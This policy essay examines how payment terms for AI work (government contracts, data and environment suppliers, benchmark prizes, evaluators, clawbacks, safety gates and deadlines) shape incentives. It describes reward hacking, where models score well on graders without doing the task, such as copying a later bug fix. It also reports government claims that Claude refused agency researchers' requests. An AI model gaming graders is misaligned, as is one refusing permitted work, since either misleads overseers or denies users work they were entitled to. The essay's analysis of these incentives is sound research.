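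The contractor for a ground-based system would receive $25 million if an early flight test succeeded and give back $15 million if it missed. For a single flight on these terms, raising the chance of a hit by ten percentage points would be worth $4 million to the contractor, so it would have a reason to pay for an extra $2 million ground test that improved its chances by that much. A capability payment can encourage testing when the buyer would see a failure and the contractor would lose money from it.

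After GAO's report, the Pentagon told officials in 2006 to link award fees to results and to make second chances the exception. A 2007 memo still allowed them to pay up to half of the available fee for satisfactory work, although GAO had recommended paying award fees only for work better than satisfactory. GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2009) found that new guidance had improved practice across government, but agencies didn't apply it consistently.

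*Defense Contracting* (GAO, 2017) found that the Pentagon had moved from award fees towards incentive fees but still needed better information on what the incentives achieved. According to GAO, contracts that combine a fixed price with an incentive formula grew from 17 per cent of spending on major defence programmes in 2010 to 49 per cent in 2019. Contractors usually bear more risk under these contracts because they absorb any cost above a ceiling price.

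### NASA's cargo flights

NASA used milestone payments to help private companies develop spacecraft that could carry supplies to the International Space Station. In 2006 it promised SpaceX $278 million and Rocketplane Kistler $207 million. Each company would receive fixed sums as it completed milestones such as design reviews, fundraising rounds and demonstration flights, and would pay for any cost overruns itself.

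NASA ended its agreement with Rocketplane Kistler in 2007, after paying about $32 million, because the company hadn't raised enough private money to meet one of its milestones. NASA then brought in Orbital Sciences instead. In the Pentagon's award-fee programmes, by contrast, a struggling contractor could collect most of its fee for years.

SpaceX first delivered cargo to the International Space Station in May 2012, more than two years later than planned, and Orbital followed in 2013. NASA owed neither company anything for the delay, but it chose to pay for more testing. It added about $118 million to each company's agreement for further milestones, including ground tests and a trial flight of Orbital's rocket. The original agreements had offered no direct payment for tests that weren't among their milestones.

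The companies also had other reasons to succeed. In 2008 NASA signed contracts worth about $3.5 billion with them for regular deliveries, and SpaceX could sell launches on the same rocket to satellite operators. A milestone payment would probably have less effect on a company that expected no later customers.

NASA could easily see whether a spacecraft had reached the station, but one successful trip is weak evidence of how often later trips will fail. Both companies later lost an uncrewed cargo flight, Orbital in 2014 and SpaceX in 2015. An AI system can likewise pass a demonstration and still have a rare fault, which an agency may not notice as quickly as a rocket explosion.

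### The Pentagon's $200 million agreements

In June 2025 the Pentagon signed an other transaction agreement with OpenAI to prototype advanced AI for military and office work. In July it announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each of the four awards had a ceiling of $200 million.

An award's ceiling is the most the government may pay, and the sum it commits at first can be much smaller. According to its notice of the OpenAI award, the Pentagon committed $1,999,998 at signing, or 1 per cent of the ceiling. It described the award as a "fixed amount" agreement, which suggests that OpenAI would bear any cost overrun, and expected the work to finish in July 2026.

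The Pentagon's announcements of the four awards didn't list milestones, the tests that the prototypes had to pass or who would run the tests. They therefore don't show whether a lab was paid for reaching an agreed accuracy, which would be a capability payment, or for delivering software or providing a service for a number of months.

As with the drone-swarm prize, the direct payment was small compared with what a leading lab spends on computing, and the prospect of later work may have mattered more. Studies that GAO reviewed found that the chance to win future government contracts can motivate a contractor more than extra profit on the current one.

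By 2026 the main public disagreement was over how the military could use the models. OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon prohibit using its models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions, according to company statements quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic lost its military contracts after a dispute over similar limits.

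### When a safeguard costs a lab its business

In February 2026, Anthropic refused defence secretary Pete Hegseth's request to remove restrictions from Claude's terms of use, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian news report based on Reuters and Al Jazeera. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States.

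On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The government normally reserves this label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The decision ended Anthropic's military contracts and barred other defence contractors from using its products in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though no court has confirmed this. If the true loss were $2 billion, keeping the restrictions would have cost Anthropic ten times the ceiling of its 2025 agreement. A rival that saw a one-in-ten chance of the same treatment would put the expected cost of a similar restriction at $200 million. Anthropic could absorb such a loss because its sales were growing quickly, but a smaller lab might have to drop its restrictions.

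The Pentagon argued that the issue was reliability. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon told the court that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. It also cited a possible military operation that Anthropic had said would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if Claude refused requests during an operation.

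Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, described much wider restrictions than Anthropic did. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he told CNBC in November that the company's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. He argued that because the Pentagon's suppliers develop weapons, software they can't use for that purpose is a supply chain risk.

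Anthropic argues that the government punished it for speaking publicly about AI safety and stretched a law meant for hostile suppliers. The company also claims in its court filing that Hegseth denied it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

Two courts have reached different results. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, rejected the designation under one of the laws. She found that it violated Anthropic's right to free speech and rested on "a desire to make a public example" of the company. She permanently blocked the government from enforcing it.

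On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. This law covers a risk from "any person", so the majority didn't require proof of bad intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. It treated his failure to follow required procedure as a harmless error. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

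The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The court also cited government requests that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had later resolved these refusals. On this reasoning, a government could treat a safeguard that a lab trains into its model as a security risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the ruling could affect other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

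Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of late November, no decision had been reported, and both Lin's order and the exclusion that the appeals court had upheld remained in force.

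OpenAI has kept some restrictions in its contracts without losing the Pentagon's business, possibly because of how they are worded. In contract language that OpenAI published in February 2026, the limit on autonomous weapons applied where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. This gave the government more influence over the limit than it would have had over one that a company set.

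### Rules that link payment to evaluation

Governments have recently asked agencies to evaluate AI systems more carefully, but have mostly let each agency decide whether payment should depend on the results. Memorandum M-25-22, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, encourages agencies buying AI to use performance-based contracts and to include terms for monitoring a system after purchase. An agency could use such terms to withhold the last payment until a system passes a test. The memorandum doesn't cover AI in national security systems, so it might not apply to the intelligence agency's system for ranking reports.

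An executive order from July 2025 requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and politically neutral. If a supplier doesn't fix a violation within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the system. If removing a $5 million system cost $1 million, the supplier would have a reason to spend up to $100,000 on checks that lowered the chance of this charge by ten percentage points, even ignoring lost sales. But the order doesn't set a standard for dangerous capabilities. A separate order from June 2026 provides for the National Security Agency to test AI models, but the tests are voluntary.

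Britain's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, generally requires public bodies to set and publish at least three performance measures for contracts worth more than £5 million. They must also assess the supplier against them at least once a year. A poor assessment could hurt the supplier's chances of winning later contracts, but it doesn't automatically reduce the payment.

The European Union has model clauses that public bodies can add to contracts for AI. A group supported by the European Commission updated them in March 2025. The clauses cover topics including risk management, accuracy and human oversight, but leave acceptance and payment to the rest of the contract. A city that used them could still owe the full price for a system that failed its evaluation, unless the contract also made payment depend on passing.

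## What are suppliers of AI training and test data paid to produce?

Like government agencies, labs that buy training and test data have to decide what to pay for and how to check it. They usually pay for an expert's time or for each finished task. Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used benchmark, instead offered prizes for questions that leading models couldn't answer. Later checks found that many of the official answers were wrong or disputed.

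### What labs buy

Much of the work is judging what a model produces. *Mercor*, Kim's profile of one large supplier, explains that labs need thousands of experts to evaluate answers, record which ones they prefer and try to make models misbehave. For example, a chemist might write a question about a reaction, supply the correct answer and mark the model's attempt.

Labs also buy reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises. Each task has an instruction and a grader, usually a program, that scores the model's attempt. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, describe a copy of Airbnb in which the model looks for the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. Suppliers can also combine several applications in one environment. In an example from SemiAnalysis, a model in the middle of a coding task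 receives a request for a new feature through a copy of the messaging app Slack.

The grader's score is a proxy for how well a model did the task, and models often get a high score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might copy the fix from a later version of the code. If the grader accepts this, training rewards the model for cheating. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment.

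The market for environments is growing quickly. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them in a year. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of Slack can cost about $300,000. A lab pays four to five times as much for exclusive use of an environment.

### Paying for time

Mercor finds experts for labs and pays many of them by the hour. According to the website AI Productivity, a dermatologist could earn up to $250 an hour, a poet $150 and a social media marketer $45. Workers on a project for Meta earned $21 an hour until late 2025, when Mercor ended that project and offered them another at $16.

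Mercor claimed in a July 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer, Real Environments*, that it pays experts more than $5 million a day. The research firm Sacra estimates that contractors receive 60 to 70 per cent of what Mercor's customers pay. If both figures held for a year, customers would pay Mercor between $2.6 billion and $3 billion.

Experts paid by the hour have no reason to rush, but they have little reason to take more care than they need to keep the job. One researcher asked Barber and Denain how a lab could be sure that contractors weren't using chatbots. Contractors who do this still get paid for their hours, so the lab pays an expert's rate for chatbot answers.

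### Paying for finished tasks

Labs typically pay suppliers $200 to $2,000 per training task, according to Barber and Denain. Paying per task rewards speed, so quality depends on how many bad tasks the buyer rejects.

Suppose a contractor receives $500 for each task that a reviewer accepts. If the contractor works carefully, each task takes ten hours and the reviewer accepts 95 per cent of them, so the contractor earns an average of $47.50 an hour. If the contractor works carelessly, each task takes four hours, and the contractor averages $75 an hour even if the reviewer rejects 40 per cent of them. Careful work pays better only if the reviewer rejects more than 62 per cent of the careless tasks.

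A cheap task can still cost a lab a lot, because the lab also pays for the computing used to train on it. Mechanize, a start-up that builds environments, estimates that this computing costs about $2,400 per task. A useless $200 task could therefore waste 12 times its price in computing. TechBriefly (2025) reports that Mechanize offers software engineers salaries of up to $500,000 to build a few detailed environments, while larger suppliers such as Scale AI and Surge AI rely more on volume. As in the earlier example of the team with 100 hours, people on a salary have less reason to neglect work that nobody measures.

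Labs want difficult tasks, but a model learns nothing from a task it always fails, because training works by comparing better attempts with worse ones. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. A success also suggests the task is possible, provided the model didn't cheat.

This rule sometimes excludes good tasks. A model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time has a 27 per cent chance of failing all 64 attempts, and an 8 per cent chance of failing all 128. A supplier can still get such a task accepted with a blind solve, in which another expert reaches the right answer without having seen it.

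### Prizes for questions that models fail

Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 academic questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes a $500,000 prize pool that paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Everyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. The organisers banned questions related to weapons of mass destruction.

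Question writers had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. A short-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right. Writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers. The reviewers had graduate degrees, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify a writer's full solution if this would take more than five minutes.

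A model almost always fails a question whose official answer is wrong, because it would have to make the same mistake as the author. The filter therefore removes many sound questions but almost no wrong ones. Suppose 5 per cent of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer. If no model gave those answers, all 3,500 would have passed the filter and made up 27 per cent of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers. If the models had been good enough to solve half of the remaining 9,500, the wrong ones would have made up 42 per cent. (The 5 per cent is invented, and some attempts were probably revised versions of the same question.)

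When every model disagrees with the official answer, an honest author can easily conclude that the question is hard when the answer is wrong. An author who rewrites a question until the models fail may also stop at an ambiguous version.

### The audit and the reply

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, published an audit of HLE's chemistry and biology questions. It checked 321 text-only questions using independent experts and an AI program that searches scientific papers (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Published research contradicted about 30 per cent of the official answers and supported about 50 per cent. The other 20 per cent depended on how one interpreted the question. The Decoder reported the contradicted share more precisely, as nearly 29 per cent (*Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers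 are wrong*).

One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Scientists have made only a few atoms of it, and chemists now expect it would be a solid at room temperature.

The organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. Experts disagreed with about 18 per cent of the answers, or 25 per cent if a single expert's disagreement counted against an answer. Phan and colleagues consider the lower figure fairer because it comes from several reviewers and gives the question's writer a chance to reply. In some cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that the others had missed. Phan and colleagues also point out that some questions draw on their writers' own experiments, which a search of published papers may not confirm.

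The organisers estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4 per cent for the whole public set. If the official answer is wrong in all of these cases, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85 per cent. A lab whose capability payment required a score of 90 per cent could then earn it only if its model had learned some of the wrong answers.

A team at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, later checked all 2,500 questions. It approved 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *HLE-Verified*). Some revisions fixed problems such as unclear wording, and the team couldn't settle the uncertain questions, so the 73 per cent it didn't approve unchanged is not the share with wrong answers. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the corrected benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions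 where the team had found errors in the wording or answer. Alibaba's own models compete on this benchmark. The team also used AI models to help with the checks, which could have biased some corrections towards answers that models already give, although human experts made the final decisions.

None of these checks shows that the prize money caused the errors. The same filter would have let wrong answers through if the question writers had worked for free, and the organisers chose winners for quality from the questions that models failed. To isolate the effect of the money, someone would have to compare questions by writers who could win a prize with those by similar writers who couldn't.

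### What reviewers can catch

A reviewer with five minutes can spot a vague question or one that asks for an opinion, but finding a wrong answer usually means solving the problem. If that took five hours per question at $100 an hour, checking all 13,000 questions that got past the models would have cost $6.5 million, 13 times the prize pool. Checking only the final 2,500 would have cost $1.25 million.

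The HLE organisers did some of this work on samples. They recruited students from leading American universities to solve some questions in full, and after publication they invited the public to report errors. Checking a sample can show how common errors are and which types of question to distrust, but it leaves most individual mistakes in place. Blind solves can find more of them, though two experts may share a misconception, and only one person may know the answer to a question about an unpublished experiment.

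### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute, built the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath with money from OpenAI. Contributors reportedly received about $300 to $1,000 for each problem. Epoch didn't mention OpenAI when it announced the benchmark in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25 per cent on the benchmark, while earlier models had scored under 2 per cent. Epoch disclosed the funding the same day.

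A contractor then complained online that Epoch had withheld information from the mathematicians who wrote the problems, and Epoch's associate director apologised, according to Fortune (2025). The Decoder, citing the complaint, reported that more than 60 mathematicians had written problems and that most had believed only Epoch would use their work.

Epoch published the main terms of its agreement in January 2025, in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

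| Term | Effect on the benchmark's independence |
|---|---|
| Epoch can test any model and publish the results | OpenAI can't suppress a bad score |
| Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose its role publicly | Readers couldn't take the funding into account |
| OpenAI owns 300 problems and can see most of the solutions | OpenAI could train a model on them |
| OpenAI can't see the solutions to 50 of the problems | Epoch can check whether a model does worse on these |
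| Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share the 300 problems | Outsiders can't easily look for errors |

The agreement did allow Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying for the work, and Epoch accepted that it should have done so more systematically.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and one of its researchers said the company hadn't used them to guide the model's development. But OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on them, and bruce questioned this arrangement in *bruce's Shortform*, a thread on an online forum. The set of 50 problems with hidden solutions could have helped settle the matter, but it wasn't finished when OpenAI announced its score.

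In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems, and said it believed most of the flags were valid (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). After human review, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. These 147 problems made up 42 per cent of the original set.

Epoch has not linked the errors to how it paid contributors, and the published terms don't suggest a connection. A simpler explanation is that the problems are so difficult that few people could check them. A typical one takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

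Epoch has since helped to build *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), a benchmark that doesn't need an answer key. It consists of 68 unsolved conjectures, and an AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Someone still has to translate each conjecture into Lean correctly, but a wrong answer can't be marked correct just because an author made the same mistake. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 per cent. This method suits mathematics much better than biology, where no program can check whether an experiment would work.

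### When the client is the lab being tested

Unlike many of a lab's staff, an outside evaluator may own no shares in the lab, but it may still depend on the lab for income. Suppose an evaluator has a $2 million yearly contract, and a critical report would lower the chance of renewal by 30 percentage points. Publishing the report would reduce the evaluator's expected income by $600,000 in the following year alone. A large firm with many clients could absorb this loss, but a small one might have to lay off staff.

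The evaluator also has a reputation to protect, since its approval means little if people think anyone can buy it. Concern for its reputation is a weaker safeguard when the lab gives nobody else access to the model, because outsiders may never learn that a report was too favorable.

Some companies both sell training resources to labs and measure the labs' models. Scale AI sells training data and helped create Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and Mercor publishes benchmarks of professional work while selling labs the means to train models for such work. A supplier in this position could sell a client practice tasks that closely resemble its own test. There is no evidence that either company has done so, but readers of a benchmark would want to know which of the labs it covers are customers of the company that helped make it.

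A contract can protect an evaluator's findings by giving the evaluator the right to publish without the lab's approval, perhaps after a short delay to remove details that would help attackers. The fee should be due when the evaluator finishes the tests, whatever the results. A three-year contract that the lab can't cancel over a bad result would also delay any financial punishment. The lab could still punish the evaluator by refusing it access to the next model, so the contract needs to guarantee access as well as payment.

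Under these terms, a supplier can still hope for further business from its client. OpenAI commissioned a harder set of problems from Epoch after the first 300, so Epoch had future income to lose. Epoch still published the errors in a benchmark that OpenAI had paid for, which is mild evidence that it was willing to use its freedom to publish. But the errors were more embarrassing for Epoch than for OpenAI, so this doesn't show whether Epoch would publish something that harmed its client.

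An evaluator should also be free to say who pays it and what the client can see in advance. Epoch now states on its FrontierMath page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. A mathematician deciding whether to contribute a problem in November 2024 couldn't have learned this from Epoch's announcement.

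## Which payment terms can limit risky development?

Letting evaluators publish their findings makes it harder for a lab to hide a danger. Payment terms can also make risky shortcuts less profitable. A payer can recover its money after an accident, withhold part of the payment for years, pay only if the lab passes a safety check, drop the deadline or offer a smaller sum.

The earlier example of a careful path and a fast path shows how much each payment term changes a lab's choice. Meeting the milestone is worth $1 billion to the lab and another $1 billion to society, while an accident costs the lab $2 billion and society $20 billion. The careful path has a 40 per cent chance of success and a 1 per cent chance of an accident, compared with 70 per cent and 5 per cent for the fast path.

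| Payment term | Careful path is worth to the lab | Fast path is worth to the lab | What society expects from the lab's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra term | $0.380bn | $0.600bn | −$0.30bn |
| Clawback of the full payment after an accident | $0.376bn | $0.565bn | −$0.30bn |
| No deadline | $0.680bn | $0.600bn | $0.50bn |
| Safety gate that catches the fast path half the time | $0.380bn | $0.250bn | $0.20bn |
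| Payment of $250 million instead of $1 billion | $0.080bn | $0.075bn | $0.20bn |

Removing the deadline benefits society most because it lets the careful path succeed more often. The gate and the smaller payment only make the fast path less attractive, and the clawback is too weak to change the lab's choice.

### Taking the money back

Under this clawback, the lab returns the whole $1 billion if an accident happens. A lab on the fast path has a 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 probability of earning and keeping the payment. Subtracting the $0.10 billion it expects to lose from accidents leaves $0.565 billion. The careful path is worth less, at 0.4 × 0.99 − 0.02 = $0.376 billion. The clawback costs a lab on the fast path only $35 million on average, while that path brings in $300 million more than the careful one before accounting for accidents. For the careful path to be worth more, the lab would have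 to return about seven times the payment it had received.

Even this overstates how well clawbacks work, because it assumes that someone traces every accident to the lab before the right to recover the money expires, and that the lab can still pay. A clawback may recover the least money after the worst accidents, because they can bankrupt the lab and leave nothing to collect.

The same problem arises with an employee's bonus. If the employee has nothing else at stake, a clawback makes the careful path better for them only if the fast path's accident risk is above about 43 per cent. A clawback works better when the fast path offers little advantage. If the fast path raised the chance of success only from 40 to 41 per cent, a clawback would make the careful path better even with a 5 per cent accident risk.

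Companies listed on American stock exchanges must already have a clawback policy, under a rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2022. If a company has to correct accounts it has already published (an accounting restatement), its executives must return any excess pay they received in the previous three financial years because of the error, even if they did nothing wrong. For example, if an executive received $2 million based on a revenue figure, and the corrected figure would have earned $1.2 million, the executive owes the company $800,000. The executive would owe nothing under this rule if the accounts were accurate but the company's AI system had caused a serious accident.

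The rule covers pay that depends on financial results, including the share price. It doesn't cover shares that vest only with time, or bonuses for benchmark scores. Anthropic became subject to the rule when it listed on Nasdaq, but Dario Amodei's 2025 awards probably fall outside it, because they depended on continued service and, for some of the shares, on the listing.

Clawbacks can also lead people to take a different shortcut. Chan, Chen, Chen and Yu (2015, *The Accounting Review*) studied American companies that had voluntarily adopted clawbacks. These companies relied less on questionable accounting to raise their reported earnings and more on business decisions, such as cutting discretionary spending. An AI lab whose clawback covered only accidents at its own sites might likewise give less attention to harm caused by customers.

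A company that wants to recover pay after a disaster needs to have agreed on that right beforehand. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. He received no severance pay and gave up shares worth about $14.6 million, but he kept about $62 million in shares and pension benefits that he was already entitled to under his contract.

### Holding back bankers' bonuses

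Deferring bonuses helps because a firm can more easily cancel money an employee hasn't received than recover money the employee may have spent. After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 group of large economies asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, for detailed standards on bankers' pay. FSB (2009) recommended that large financial institutions defer 40 to 60 per cent of the bonuses of senior executives and others who could expose the firm to serious risk, with a larger share deferred for the most senior people. It also recommended that the deferral last at least three years and that banks cancel unpaid portions if the business does badly.

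The FSB also wanted employees to promise not to insure themselves against losing their bonuses. Suppose a bank defers a trader's $1 million bonus, and the trader buys a policy that pays $1 million if the bank cancels the bonus. The deferral then gives the trader no extra reason to be careful. A researcher at an AI lab could similarly weaken the effect of a deferred share award by betting that the shares will fall.

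The standards set different pay rules for people who take risks and people who check those risks. Risk takers should receive more than half of their bonuses in shares or similar assets, which they must keep for some time. Banks should set pay for risk and compliance staff independently of other business areas and measure their performance mainly by how well they do their own jobs. Scholl's proposal to pay AI evaluators in cash rests on similar reasoning, although the FSB did not rule out shares for risk and compliance staff.

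Britain set stricter rules than the FSB's minimum but has since relaxed them. Until October 2025 its most senior bankers had to wait eight years for their full bonus, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025). They now wait four, and can receive the first part after one year instead of three. The minimum that banks must defer from a £1 million bonus has also fallen, from £600,000 to £468,000 (40 per cent of the first £660,000 and 60 per cent of the rest).

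The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, explained the change in *PS21/25* (2025). It had examined how long the bad results of risky decisions took to come to light. About 70 per cent emerged within four years, but less than half within three, so about three in ten would still emerge after a four-year deferral had ended. The PRA thought other rules would make up for this, including an expectation that banks freeze the bonuses of anyone under investigation. It also wanted British banks to be able to compete for staff with banks in countries that had shorter deferrals.

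There is less evidence on whether deferral works than its wide use might suggest. In *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022), Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp model a bank that must delay a manager's bonus. They find that a moderate delay reliably improves risk management only if the manager has good offers elsewhere. Otherwise, the effect depends on how quickly information about the manager's decisions arrives. A very long delay worsens risk management, because motivating careful work becomes so expensive that the bank settles for less of it. AI researchers have good offers elsewhere, so the model gives some support for a moderate delay in their bonuses, though it is about banks.

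Harris, Mercieca, Soane and Tanaka (2018) tested limits on bonuses in a laboratory experiment for the Bank of England. Participants took less risk when the experimenters capped their bonuses or could cancel them after a bad result. But this effect could disappear when participants had to reach a high performance target to receive any bonus. Capability payments have such a target, which is a reason to doubt that caps and clawbacks would restrain a team trying to reach a milestone.

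Limits on bonuses can also lead employers to raise fixed pay instead. The European Union capped bankers' bonuses at the amount of their fixed pay, or twice that amount with shareholders' approval. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner found that banks raised executives' fixed pay to compensate, and found no fall in the banks' risk-taking. Britain has since removed the cap (Shamsee, Loxley and colleagues, 2025).

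Regulators continue to adjust these rules. The FSB found that 14 of 29 jurisdictions had changed their requirements since 2021, according to *Risk and Pay* (2024) by the pay consultancy Guerdon Associates. The consultancy thinks the failures of Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank prompted the FSB's review.

The main objection to deferral at an AI lab is that researchers would leave for a rival that pays sooner. A researcher who values money 20 per cent less for each year of delay would need a promise of about $2.44 million in four years to give up $1 million now. A rival could also replace any deferred pay the researcher loses by leaving, which would remove the incentive to be careful. British bank rules cover such replacement payments, but AI labs have no equivalent.

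A lab could limit the cost by deferring pay for only a few people. The PRA expects banks to consider whether the highest-paid 0.3 per cent of their staff are risk takers. At Anthropic, which has about 5,300 employees, 0.3 per cent would be about 16 people. A lab would also want to include anyone with the power to approve a release, whatever their pay. The objection would be weaker still if all the leading labs adopted the same terms, which is why the FSB asked countries to apply its standards consistently.

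### Paying only after a safety check

A safety gate makes payment depend on passing a safety check as well as meeting the milestone. If an audit has a chance *d* of catching a lab that took the fast path, that lab can expect 0.7 × (1 − *d*) − 0.10, in billions of dollars. This is less than the careful path's 0.38 when *d* is more than about 0.31, so an audit that catches one careless lab in three would be just enough to make the careful path more profitable.

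A gate is more effective than a clawback after an accident because it is triggered by careless work, which every lab on the fast path has done, while only one in twenty has an accident. A clawback triggered by proof of skipped tests would therefore work as well as a gate if the payer were just as likely to find the proof and recover the money.

The calculation assumes that the audit never fails a careful lab. If it wrongly fails one careful lab in five, it has to catch about 43 per cent of careless ones. The calculation also assumes that a lab that fails the audit can still have an accident. If the audit prevents the accident, it has to catch about 37 per cent of careless labs, more than in the original calculation, because a lab that fails also avoids the $2 billion loss. Preventing the accident is better for everyone, even though it gives the lab less reason to fear the audit.

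The more serious problem is that the auditor may not report what it finds. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid the auditors for accuracy.

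Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. This is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid matters, although the experiment changed several things at once. A capability contract could copy much of the design by having investors and labs pay into a fund that assigns auditors. However, it is easier to repeat a measurement of chimney smoke than a judgement about whether an AI model is safe.

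A gate also gives the lab a reason to hide bad news. Suppose an audit would catch the fast path half the time if the lab disclosed everything, but only a quarter of the time if it withheld some test results. Withholding them raises the value of the fast path from $0.25 billion to $0.425 billion, making it worth more than the careful path again. Boeing had a similar incentive under its rebate agreement with Southwest.

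The payer can respond with a clawback for concealment. If the lab had to return the whole payment when someone later discovered the hidden results, a discovery chance of about 9 per cent would be enough to make the careful path the better choice for the lab again. The clawback works in the example because it adds to a gate that already catches some careless labs. It also gives more power to staff who know about the concealment, since a single report to the payer could cost the lab $1 billion. The contract would therefore need to protect them from dismissal.

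Written standards can miss problems even when nobody conceals anything. The American bank that paid loan officers for volume had a quality condition in its bonus plan, but defaults still rose, probably because reviewers could not see the doubts that officers formed in interviews. An auditor who reads a lab's test scores might likewise miss what its testers found worrying, so interviewing the testers privately would help.

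### Moving the deadline

Removing the deadline makes the careful path the better choice for the lab because six more months raise that path's chance of success to 70 per cent. This assumes that the extra time doesn't help the fast path. If it raised the fast path's chance of success above 78 per cent, the lab would still choose the fast path.

Payers have good reasons to want a deadline. An investor may not be able to keep $1 billion available indefinitely, and a lab with no deadline might put its best people on something else. A payment that falls gradually after the target date, instead of dropping from $1 billion to zero in a day, would partly address these concerns. In the example, the careful path remains more attractive as long as the payment after six months is more than about $733 million, so the payer could deduct up to $44 million for each month of delay.

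Competition can create a deadline even when the contract has none. The careful path would remain better only if the chance of a rival claiming the money during the extra six months was below about 27 per cent. Removing the deadline is therefore more useful in an investment contract with one lab than in a prize that only the first team can win.

Drug approvals give some evidence that deadlines affect safety. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has agreed to decide on most new drugs by target dates. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, but Carpenter and other colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2012. The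 FDA may take longer over drugs that are harder to judge, so the deadline might not explain the whole difference.

A contract can also extend a lab's deadline to give outsiders time to test the model. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order that encourages AI developers to give the US government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). If a lab must release a model by 30 June to be paid, it would have to finish the model by the end of May to give this early access. Extending the contract's deadline by 30 days would leave the lab as much time for its own tests as it had before.

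### Smaller payments and capped profits

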